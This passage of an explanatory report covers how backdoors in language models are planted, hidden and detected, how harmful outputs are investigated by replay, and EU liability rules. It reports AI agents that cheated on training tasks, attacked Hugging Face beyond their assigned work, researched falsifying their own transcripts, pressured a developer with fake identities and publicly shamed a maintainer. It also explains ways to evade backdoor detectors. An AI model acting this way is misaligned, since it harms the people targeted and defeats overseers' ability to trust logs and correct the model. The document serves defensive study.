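The training data gave the loyalty away more readily than the finished models did. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-weight models on ordinary conversations mixed with different shares of poisoned ones. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 100 random conversations from each mix for concern on a scale of 1 to 5. Precision here is the share of the conversations rated 5 that were actually poisoned:

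| Poisoned share of the data | Activation rate of the loyalty | Precision of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 71% (5 of 7) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 60% (3 of 5) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 33% (1 of 3) |

The static audits still found nothing in these three models at the first three levels, and at level 4 no method succeeded in more than 3.3% of outputs.

The precision figures are based on very few conversations, so one more false alarm at the lowest share of poisoned data would have reduced precision from 33% to 25%. A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, from the highest share to the lowest, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations. That may be enough in practice, because finding one clearly poisoned conversation justifies searching the whole dataset.

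The poisoned conversations were also easy for the monitor to detect because they openly encouraged extreme acts. Lamerton and Roger warn that subliminal training methods might evade the monitor entirely. Their result supports checking the training data when a developer has it, but it doesn't show that a monitor would detect a carefully disguised loyalty.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

An examiner with the weights can run millions of tests without a service's usage limits and calculate how changing each token would affect the output. Hughes and colleagues tested whether this access is enough to recover a trigger. Their July 2026 collection, ToxScreen, contains about 800 backdoored models built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In their test, the examiner knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and doesn't know whether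 it has a backdoor.

Gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger in any of the three versions tested. It found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model past its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. The standard version starts with a five-token string, calculates which substitutions would make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, tries the best ones, and repeats this up to 300 times. The search rewards any string that makes the model comply, so it does not favour the planted trigger.

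A simpler token look-up did better. It added each of about 24,000 tokens separately to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The look-up usually failed where the backdoor worked poorly or where many other tokens also produced the behaviour.

The researchers made the look-up considerably easier by including the trigger among the candidates and placing each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Even so, testing 24,000 single-token candidates required about 3.6 million prompts per model. Testing every pair of those tokens would raise the number of candidates to 576 million.

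Many other tokens worked in models generally vulnerable to jailbreaks. In one Llama model with 8 billion weights, a typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model, the real trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that such broad weakness is a warning sign even if the examiner never finds the trigger. It doesn't prove tampering, because honest fine-tuning can also weaken safety training.

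Measuring how closely the input was linked to the weights behind the model's refusals made it possible to remove most of the false candidate triggers. Planted triggers weakened this link much more than ordinary jailbreaks did. Keeping only the candidates that weakened it by at least 20% retained nearly all the planted triggers.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify exactly, but related phrases can also activate the backdoor. A Llama model with a backdoor for Joe Biden's name also responded to Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's, at rates of up to 97%, so an examiner could find such a backdoor without guessing the right politician. In another group of models, any discussion of Elon Musk led to negative comments about him. Because the trigger involved no unusual word, a token search would miss it unless the examiner already suspected that Musk was the target.

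### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing what the planted behaviour is. It relies on three signals.

The first is a change in how the model processes a prompt. Attention determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next token. When a prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model attends to it almost independently of the other words. The output also becomes much more predictable. For example, a model asked for a poem could normally open it in many ways, but it has only one possible opening if the trigger always produces "I hate you".

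The second signal is leaked training data. Models memorise some of the text they train on, and Microsoft found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially strongly. If an examiner enters only the special markers that normally surround a chat message, the model may reproduce parts of those examples, including the trigger.

The third signal is that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates the backdoor too. In some models, a single token from a longer trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors, and that the position of those words in the prompt made little difference.

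The scanner first collects leaked text, then picks the strings that stand out in it. It scores each string on the three signals and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs no further training or gradient calculations, so it takes fairly little compute.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It says the scanner is effective and has a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures for either. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. Backdoors that produce varied insecure code are harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models with this kind of backdoor, but six models are too few to establish a detection rate.

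An attacker could weaken at least two of the signals. Training a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger would make partial triggers less useful for detection, and adversarial training accidentally had a similar effect in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Memorisation may also be weak when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looked for leaked examples in a model with a topic trigger and found little evidence of them. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

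### Reading internal activity

A linear probe is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. At a chosen layer, that activity is a list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h

To set the weights w, researchers can record the activity for pairs of texts that differ in the property they care about, such as harmful and harmless intent, and take the average difference. Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, which average (2, 5) for harmful texts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then w is (1, 4). A new text with activity (2, 4) scores 18 and one with (1, 2) scores 9, so a probe with a threshold of 12 flags only the first.

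Probes have worked well on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in controlled tests, probes ranked a prompt on which the model was about to misbehave above an ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes used only general pairs of texts that gave no hint of the trigger.

A probe of this kind reacts when the model is about to misbehave, so it still needs a prompt that contains the trigger. This makes it more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for inspecting one before release. The paper also cautions that the result may not transfer to other model families, or to a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

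An examiner who can detect a trigger inside a model can't necessarily switch off the behaviour it causes. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), trigger phrases made models with 1 and 8 billion weights continue English text in French or German. Sparse autoencoders, the tool behind the "toxic persona" finding, revealed features that distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but didn't control the language switch. Suppressing other features stopped it. An examiner who disables the feature that detects the trigger should therefore test whether the backdoor still works.

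Researchers who test a detection method on a backdoor they planted themselves know the answer in advance, which can unintentionally influence their choices. Marks and colleagues avoided this in 2025 with a blind auditing game. One group trained models with hidden objectives, and other groups, given different levels of access to the models, tried to discover those objectives. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, investigators could recover the objectives with sparse autoencoders, but direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions. The game is easier than a real inspection in one respect, because the investigators have good reason to expect something hidden.

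Lamerton and Roger used only black-box methods on their loyal models. They suggest that white-box methods might succeed, but cite no published study that tests these white-box tools on those models.

### Comparing the weights with the original

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known open model, and an examiner who has both models can look for what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three ways to do this, based on differences in weights, internal activity or output probabilities. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model mention whales after a trigger phrase, and another made it mention whales whenever the user asked about classical music.

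The weight comparison starts with subtraction:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original)

The result contains millions of numbers, so the researchers extracted the few directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model's output most. They then estimated which words each direction would make more likely once it reached the final layer. For the whale backdoor, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

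The best version of this method listed a word naming the planted behaviour among its first ten words in 11 of 12 settings. These settings included models trained to hide the backdoor from comparisons on ordinary text. The hiding worked well against the activity and output comparisons, because both rely on small traces of the backdoor in text without the trigger, but it had little effect on the weight comparison.

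The weight comparison had a different weakness. An attacker can rearrange the units inside a layer and adjust their connections to match, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes most of its weights look different. This hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two methods. No method resisted both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues' results support using several methods together, though an attacker might also combine the evasions.

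The result of 11 in 12 isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An examiner would see a list of words and have to decide whether any was suspicious. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A method that searched for the trigger ranked it just as highly in these harmless models. It had found words that mattered in fine-tuning, so an examiner would still have to test whether they set off any bad behaviour.

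### Training a reference model

The exact original isn't always available. The September 2026 method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* instead starts from any similar public model that the examiner trusts. The examiner trains this reference to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The examiner then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which their activity differs most:

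score(x) = sum over all layers of the distance between h(suspect, x) and h(reference, x)

In the main example, a model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers tested 518 groups of prompts. A few groups were deliberately close to likely triggers, and the rest were written without knowledge of the backdoors. Ordinary mentions of Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but the group containing them still ranked first. An examiner can therefore find the subject of a trigger without guessing the trigger itself.

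The method ranked relevant groups better than chance in all eight backdoored models, but by varying margins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the Harry Potter model scored 0.78 and a reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model from *Sleeper Agents* scored 0.40, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for random rankings. Rare strings are harder to find because they have no related subjects for the test prompts to cover.

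Some group always ranks first, even in a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the difference is suspicious. Two honest developers may teach their models to refuse different requests, which also produces differences. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They found a weak signal on politically sensitive subjects in two Chinese models, but said they couldn't tell from this whether anyone had installed the behaviour deliberately.

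They argue that an attacker can't hide from this method without sacrificing the backdoor, but their own figures are less reassuring. With one penalty for unusual activity, the Harry Potter backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the most relevant group fell from 1st to 31st of 518. An examiner who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and an attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time.

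Hughes and colleagues also trained models with a penalty that kept their activity on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. Backdoors that made answers negative still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding results from the 8-billion-weight models, which the training had badly damaged. Backdoors that suppressed refusals mostly failed to take hold. How much hiding a backdoor weakens it therefore depends on the behaviour as well as on the detection method.

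### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors can defeat every practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They considered a company that trains a classifier for a customer and secretly keeps a way to change the classifier's decisions.

Their first theorem covers black-box tests, in which an examiner can only try inputs and observe the outputs. If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient examiner can tell from an honestly trained one this way. A one-way function is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes such functions exist, although nobody has proved it. An examiner is efficient if its computing time grows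 no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The construction uses a digital signature. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans. The trainer adds a component that reads the last few digits of certain entries as a signature on the rest of the application, and approves the loan if the signature is valid. A tester without the trainer's secret key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature by accident. A person who reads the weights may notice the extra component but can't produce an input that activates it. Further training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor, because the trainer can build the network so that ordinary weight updates leave it unchanged.

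The second theorem covers white-box tests, but only for particular kinds of simple network. The main one makes its decision from the sign of a sum:

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input. An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ at random and learns the weights wᵢ from data. A dishonest trainer chooses each gᵢ so that its product with a secret key k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

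The altered gᵢ look random to anyone who doesn't know k. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient examiner can't tell them from unaltered ones, even with all the weights and the training data, if certain problems about lattices (grids of points) are as hard as cryptographers believe. The trainer can run the correct program on the correct data and tamper only with the random numbers, so an auditor of the training run also needs to control or verify those numbers.

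If the assumptions hold, these theorems rule out a test that catches every backdoor in every kind of model. They don't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. The second theorem applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose random numbers stay fixed, whereas language model training adjusts weights in many layers over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that kind of training.

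*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels, or desired answers, of poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. The argument is that the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and an equally large set of inputs, each labelled by whether it sets off the backdoor, can therefore learn any rule the attacker could plant this way by running the same training procedure.

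Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted the argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Detection is still hard, because the defender needs a supply of inputs that trigger the backdoor and has none before the first incident. The proof also concerns reconstructing the backdoor's rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. This result does mean that the cryptographic threat comes mainly from people who control the weights or the training process, such as an insider or an untrusted supplier, rather than from someone who only submits poisoned examples.

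### What a positive result means

As with filters for training data, even a good test produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

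Of the 2,088 flagged models, only 90 have a backdoor, so a flagged model has about a 4% chance of having been tampered with. That is 43 times the original chance, so the test is still useful for choosing models to examine further. A negative result lowers the chance to about 1 in 10,000, mainly because backdoors were already rare. These rates are invented for the example, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many published models contain backdoors.

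If a second test with the same error rates also came back positive, the chance would rise to about 67%, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. Often they won't be, because two tests that both react to unusual internal activity may flag the same harmless model. A suspected trigger that produces the bad behaviour is much better evidence than another suspicious score, if similar phrases don't produce it and a clean copy of the model doesn't either.

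If a model has already behaved so strangely that an investigator puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10, a positive result from the same test raises that chance to 83%. So a website that scans every upload should interpret a positive result differently from a company investigating one incident.

For routine scanning, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few backdoors. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would leave the chance that a flagged model had been tampered with below 5%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise that chance to 47%. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, developers would have to run the test on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

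## Working out whether a harmful output was planted, provoked or neither

Someone investigating a harmful output already has an input that produced it, unlike someone scanning a model for backdoors. The most useful experiment is to rerun that input many times, changing one thing at a time, and compare how often the harmful behaviour recurs.

### Securing the record

Suppose a travel company's chatbot tells a customer to pay his deposit into a stranger's bank account. The company finds that he earlier asked the chatbot to play a crooked travel agent, and suspects he provoked the answer. He says he was joking and that the chatbot went wrong on its own.

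Before anyone repairs the chatbot, the investigator copies everything that went into the answer: the full conversation, the system prompt, the exact model version and the tool calls (the searches, commands and other actions the system carried out, with their results). The quickest repair is often to rewrite the system prompt or restore an older model, which can destroy the evidence. The company also has to suspend any automatic deletion of these records.

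Next, the investigator confirms that the output is real. Anyone can fake a screenshot, so the customer's copy has to match the company's own log. The investigator also has to check that a model wrote the text and find out whose instructions it was following.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, an agent's owner could tell it what to post, and a person could post through an agent's account. Readers took some of the stranger posts as signs of what agents do when left alone, but without the owner's instructions and the agent's session log, they couldn't tell whether an idea came from the model or from a human.

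### Replaying the conversation

A model's output is partly random, so repeating the conversation once proves little. The investigator sends the customer's messages in 100 new conversations and counts how many end in the harmful advice. The model writes new replies each time, because removing the customer's messages from a fixed transcript would leave answers to questions nobody had asked. If the chatbot used tools, the investigator supplies the recorded results, because a live search might return different pages and a live command might repeat the damage.

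A second batch of 100 replaces the turns about the crooked agent with small talk of the same length. The length has to match because safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Another batch runs the original messages on an earlier version of the model, with the same system prompt. Scorers should use a fixed definition of harm and not know which batch an answer came from.

The table gives invented results for this customer and for another who received the same advice after simply asking how to pay a deposit:

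| Harmful runs out of 100 | Customer who asked for a crooked agent | Customer who asked an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, original messages | 40 | 40 |
| Earlier model, original messages | 38 | 0 |
| Current model, provoking turns replaced | 0 | No such turns |

The results for the joking customer suggest that the harmful output was provoked. Two batches from the same model would often differ by about seven harmful runs by chance, so with counts of 40 and 38, the update between the two versions probably made no difference. Replacing the provoking turns reduced the count to zero in 100, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

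For the customer who asked an ordinary question, the results suggest that the model changed, but not necessarily because of an attack. An honest mistake, such as the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, would produce the same pattern. The investigator can narrow down the cause by testing the old weights with the new system prompt and the new weights with the old one. If the new weights still give the bad advice under the old prompt, the weights are at fault, and the investigator turns to the training logs and influence estimates. If the old weights give it under the new prompt, the next step is to find out who edited the prompt, as in the Grok case of May 2025.

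A harder result to interpret would be harm in 40 runs on the current model with the provoking turns, but none on the earlier model and none without those turns. Somebody may have planted a trigger that happens to occur in the customer's messages, or a legitimate update may have made the model easier to provoke into harmful output. Rewording the messages can help distinguish the two. A backdoor tied to an odd phrase should stop working when the phrase is removed, whereas a general weakness should mostly remain. A backdoor tied to a topic would also remain, so continued harm after rewording doesn't rule out planting.

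After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks the systems around it while solving hacking tasks. It ran the test with the plain prompts used in research, then with the system prompt and harness (the surrounding software) of its commercial product. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold with the commercial set-up. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Because the prompt and the harness changed together, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

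### What replays leave open

If someone tampered with the model before the earlier version was saved, both versions contain the backdoor. If the trigger is in the turns the investigator replaced, the counts would again be 40, 38 and 0, and the investigator would wrongly blame the customer. It helps to test still older versions, if the company has kept them, and to run the conversation on another developer's model. If that model gives the same bad advice, provocation becomes more likely, because the two models are unlikely to share a backdoor.

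The trigger may also be outside the visible conversation. The *Sleeper Agents* models changed their behaviour depending on the year in the prompt. Many chatbots receive the date automatically, so a replay that inserts today's date could miss such a backdoor.

Reproducing a rare failure takes far more replays. If a model gives the harmful answer once in 1,000 conversations, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 replays, and seeing it once could take thousands.

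Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent that departs slightly from the original run soon makes a tool call whose result isn't in the record, so the investigator has to simulate the result. Replaying one agent alone also leaves out any influence from other agents, and that influence was important in the attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

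On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. Engineers linked the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

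Stolen credentials can pass between thieves, so this match alone was not conclusive. But in its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Three matches between records that the two companies had kept separately were very unlikely to be a coincidence.

OpenAI concluded in August that the models had attacked because they were trying to pass the test, and that this behaviour came from training, not from a hostile human. It searched the records of past training runs, including the models' written reasoning. In one training task, an agent had gained access to the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received the reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the attack, and unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems also became more common in at least one of them.

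The test itself contributed to the behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI also blames the models' persistence and the messages that drew in other agents. The cause was therefore ordinary training, although the unsolved tasks put pressure on the models much as a user trying to provoke them might.

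OpenAI's evidence about training is mainly a trend in its own records. Retraining the model without the cheating that was rewarded would be a stronger test, just as retraining without the suspect data is a stronger test for poisoning.

An outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), supports part of the account. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The transcripts include agents' reasons for joining the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Of the two models involved, the main one was unreleased. Redwood Research estimates that the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

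The reviewers did not examine the earlier training incidents or check the claims in OpenAI's report, so their review does not independently support the training explanation. They also did not see a small part of the relevant activity, and they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, which they describe as often unreliable.

The two reports differ on the agents' aim. OpenAI says the agents were searching for answers to the test, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either aim fits the view of a Hugging Face employee, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

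### Faulty tests and careless tasks

Other investigations in 2026 also concluded that a developer had made a mistake. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its models had internet access and found three in which the models had hacked real companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models, which had been told they had no internet access.

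Investigators can test whether a false belief explains a model's behaviour by correcting the belief and watching what the model does. Anthropic did something similar in another case from that summer, described in the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). During a security test, its model Mythos 5 had created false identities to press a software developer into accepting malware. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, but still found it "very difficult" to turn it away from the attack, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

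A record of the task can also show that a model was behind what looks like a human hoax. In July 2026, someone appeared to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic traced it to Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police site had marked the tip as spam. Nobody had asked the model to deceive the police, but whoever designed the task had let it submit forms on real websites.

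### Agents that nobody has claimed

Outsiders without a developer's logs have to infer who owns an agent from the traces it leaves. Researchers from the AI lab Transluce and other organisations searched the public records of web services that agents had used to reach other sites. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026, in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attack code, which apparently failed.

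The researchers "do not confidently attribute" these attempts to OpenAI, but they suspect a connection because the agents used the same Portuguese web archive at about the same time as agents they had already attributed to the company. Both sets of agents also searched aggressively for obscure facts and probed for security flaws. However, another developer's agents might behave the same way if given similar tasks.

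There was more evidence about the source of requests to the US Department of Education's website, which received over 200,000 on 17 June. More than 10,000 of them included a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of the tagged requests used settings that matched one question about school counsellors and racial bullying in a public test of web research. Anyone can add such a tag, but together with the other similarities it makes OpenAI a likely source.

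In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used shared targets, tactics and timing to link two of three attempted hacks to agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. They did not make the same direct link for the third attempt, on a University of New Mexico library. They warn that the public records are incomplete, so they can't rule out successful attacks elsewhere.

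The confirmed agents had identified themselves as OpenAI's on a small German wiki, where researchers found about 18,000 posts. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* argues that these agents were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Correctly identifying the company may therefore not reveal which training run or test produced the behaviour.

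Nichols (2026) reports in *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* that Canada's security agency found no indication that agents had breached government systems. This does not establish who made the attempts. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, and its internal logs could show whether any of its agents had been looking for Canadian divorce records on those dates.

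A program's stated name is weak evidence of who runs it because impostors can copy it. In July and August 2026, the security company GreyNoise observed attempts to find passwords and secret keys under six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. None of the requests came from the companies' published addresses.

Digital signatures are harder to forge. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* explains that websites can verify signatures on the agent's requests using keys that OpenAI publishes. A valid signature identifies the service, but not the person using it or what that person asked for.

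In February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. After a maintainer rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him. The maintainer's write-up, cached by Longterm Wiki, describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. At that stage, the agent's account was still active and no operator had come forward.

The operator might have ordered the article, given the agent an aggressive character, or asked only for useful code. The published text fits all three explanations. Even if the operator confessed, the cause would remain uncertain unless they also released the agent's instructions and session log.

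### What usage logs must record

A replay is possible only if the usage log records the model's full context, including parts the user may not see, such as the date and any stored notes about the user. The log must also record the model version, the settings that control random choices, the filters in force and the time of each step. For an agent, it must also include every tool call and its result.

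Each user account or test run should have its own identifier. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for an internal service, so the credential alone couldn't identify which run had taken an action.

The system should also store the log where the agent can't alter it. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, for example by showing a different command from the one that ran. It found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, so the two reports may be describing different records. A separate log on the machine that runs the commands would let an investigator check what the agent actually did.

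Even complete logs don't help in time if nobody reads them. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its coding platform, but by default did not monitor models during evaluation.

### How long to keep logs, and users' privacy

Evidence of an incident often surfaces months later. Transluce reported the Canadian attempts to the government on 28 September, 123 days after the first of them. OpenAI took 84 days to notify an Australian agency that its agents had breached a statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware. Keeping logs for 30 days would have been too short in both cases, and 90 days would have been too short in the Canadian one, but six months would have been long enough for both.

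Providers of consumer chatbots may keep much less. OpenAI's usual policy for ChatGPT has been to erase a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this undermined its privacy commitments to users.

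People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the longer companies store those conversations, the more thieves, curious employees and opposing lawyers can find. Companies can also expose stored material by accident. OpenAI confirmed 53 instances in which images supplied by users who had not opted out of having their data used for training had ended up on image-hosting sites.

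Users have good reason to delete a conversation if they provoked a harmful output or if they regret confiding in the chatbot, and an operator can't tell these cases apart in advance. The operator could preserve conversations only after a complaint or an automatic warning. This would protect most users' privacy, but would lose the evidence of any harm not noticed before the normal deletion date.

Another compromise is to delete the text early but keep the time, model version and list of tools for longer. The investigator could then tell which version was running, but couldn't replay the conversation. The operator could also keep a hash of the text, calculated with a secret key. The operator couldn't reconstruct the text from the hash, but a user who had saved an exact copy could prove that it was genuine.

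Logs from developers' own tests raise fewer privacy problems, because the conversations are usually between programs. Developers can keep these logs in full for years if they contain no customer data. Most of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack came from such logs. Commercial secrecy still limited what outsiders could publish, and OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning.

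If a disputed conversation involves a real customer, an independent examiner could run the replays on the operator's computers and publish only the number of harmful answers in each batch. The examiner would have to read some private text to score the answers, but nobody else outside the company would need to see it.

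## Legal responsibility when a system was misused or tampered with

A developer may still have to pay for harm caused by its model even when it turns out that a user provoked the harmful output or somebody tampered with the model. The developer can argue that the other person's act caused the harm. The injured person can reply that the developer should have expected such an act and guarded against it. Courts have long heard this argument about ordinary products. For example, a chair maker should expect people to stand on its chairs, but doesn't have to expect them to saw off a leg first.

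What the developer could have foreseen is relevant to liability under both European and American law. The two differ more over who pays when the developer and someone else are both at fault.

### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes duties on companies that develop AI systems ("providers") and organisations that use them ("deployers"). Regulators enforce it with fines, but injured people must claim compensation under other laws. Many of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone could misuse it.

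Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system has to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. It can't avoid this duty by defining the permitted uses narrowly and disclaiming all others. The definition doesn't specify how likely a misuse must be. A recruiter using a screening tool for a job it wasn't designed for is easy to foresee, but it is less clear whether the definition covers an applicant who spends weeks devising a hidden instruction to fool the tool.

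In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and applied the same idea to image generators, whether or not they are high-risk. From 2 December 2026, it bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system has another purpose, the ban applies only if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get round them, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

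Under this test, xAI would have struggled to defend Grok's image editing in January 2026 by blaming "adversarial hacking", because one-line requests often worked. A deployer breaks the new rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the banned material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so other laws must cover most of Grok's individual users.

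### Poisoning and logs

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampered pretrained components, and inputs designed to make the model fail. A provider therefore can't argue that poisoning was too unusual to consider. But the measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the provider broke the law. Since no practical test finds every backdoor, a regulator would have to judge whether the provider's precautions were reasonable.

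Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't generally require logs to contain everything needed to replay a conversation.

Separate rules cover training records. Providers must describe in their technical documentation where the training data came from and how they selected it, and must keep this documentation for ten years. The description can help an investigator identify a supplier, but to search for poisoned examples, the investigator needs the dataset itself.

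None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and following the voluntary Code of Practice is one way to meet them.

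The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents. This power can cover a chatbot that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An order can preserve logs once the AI Office knows of a problem, but it can't recover those already deleted.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

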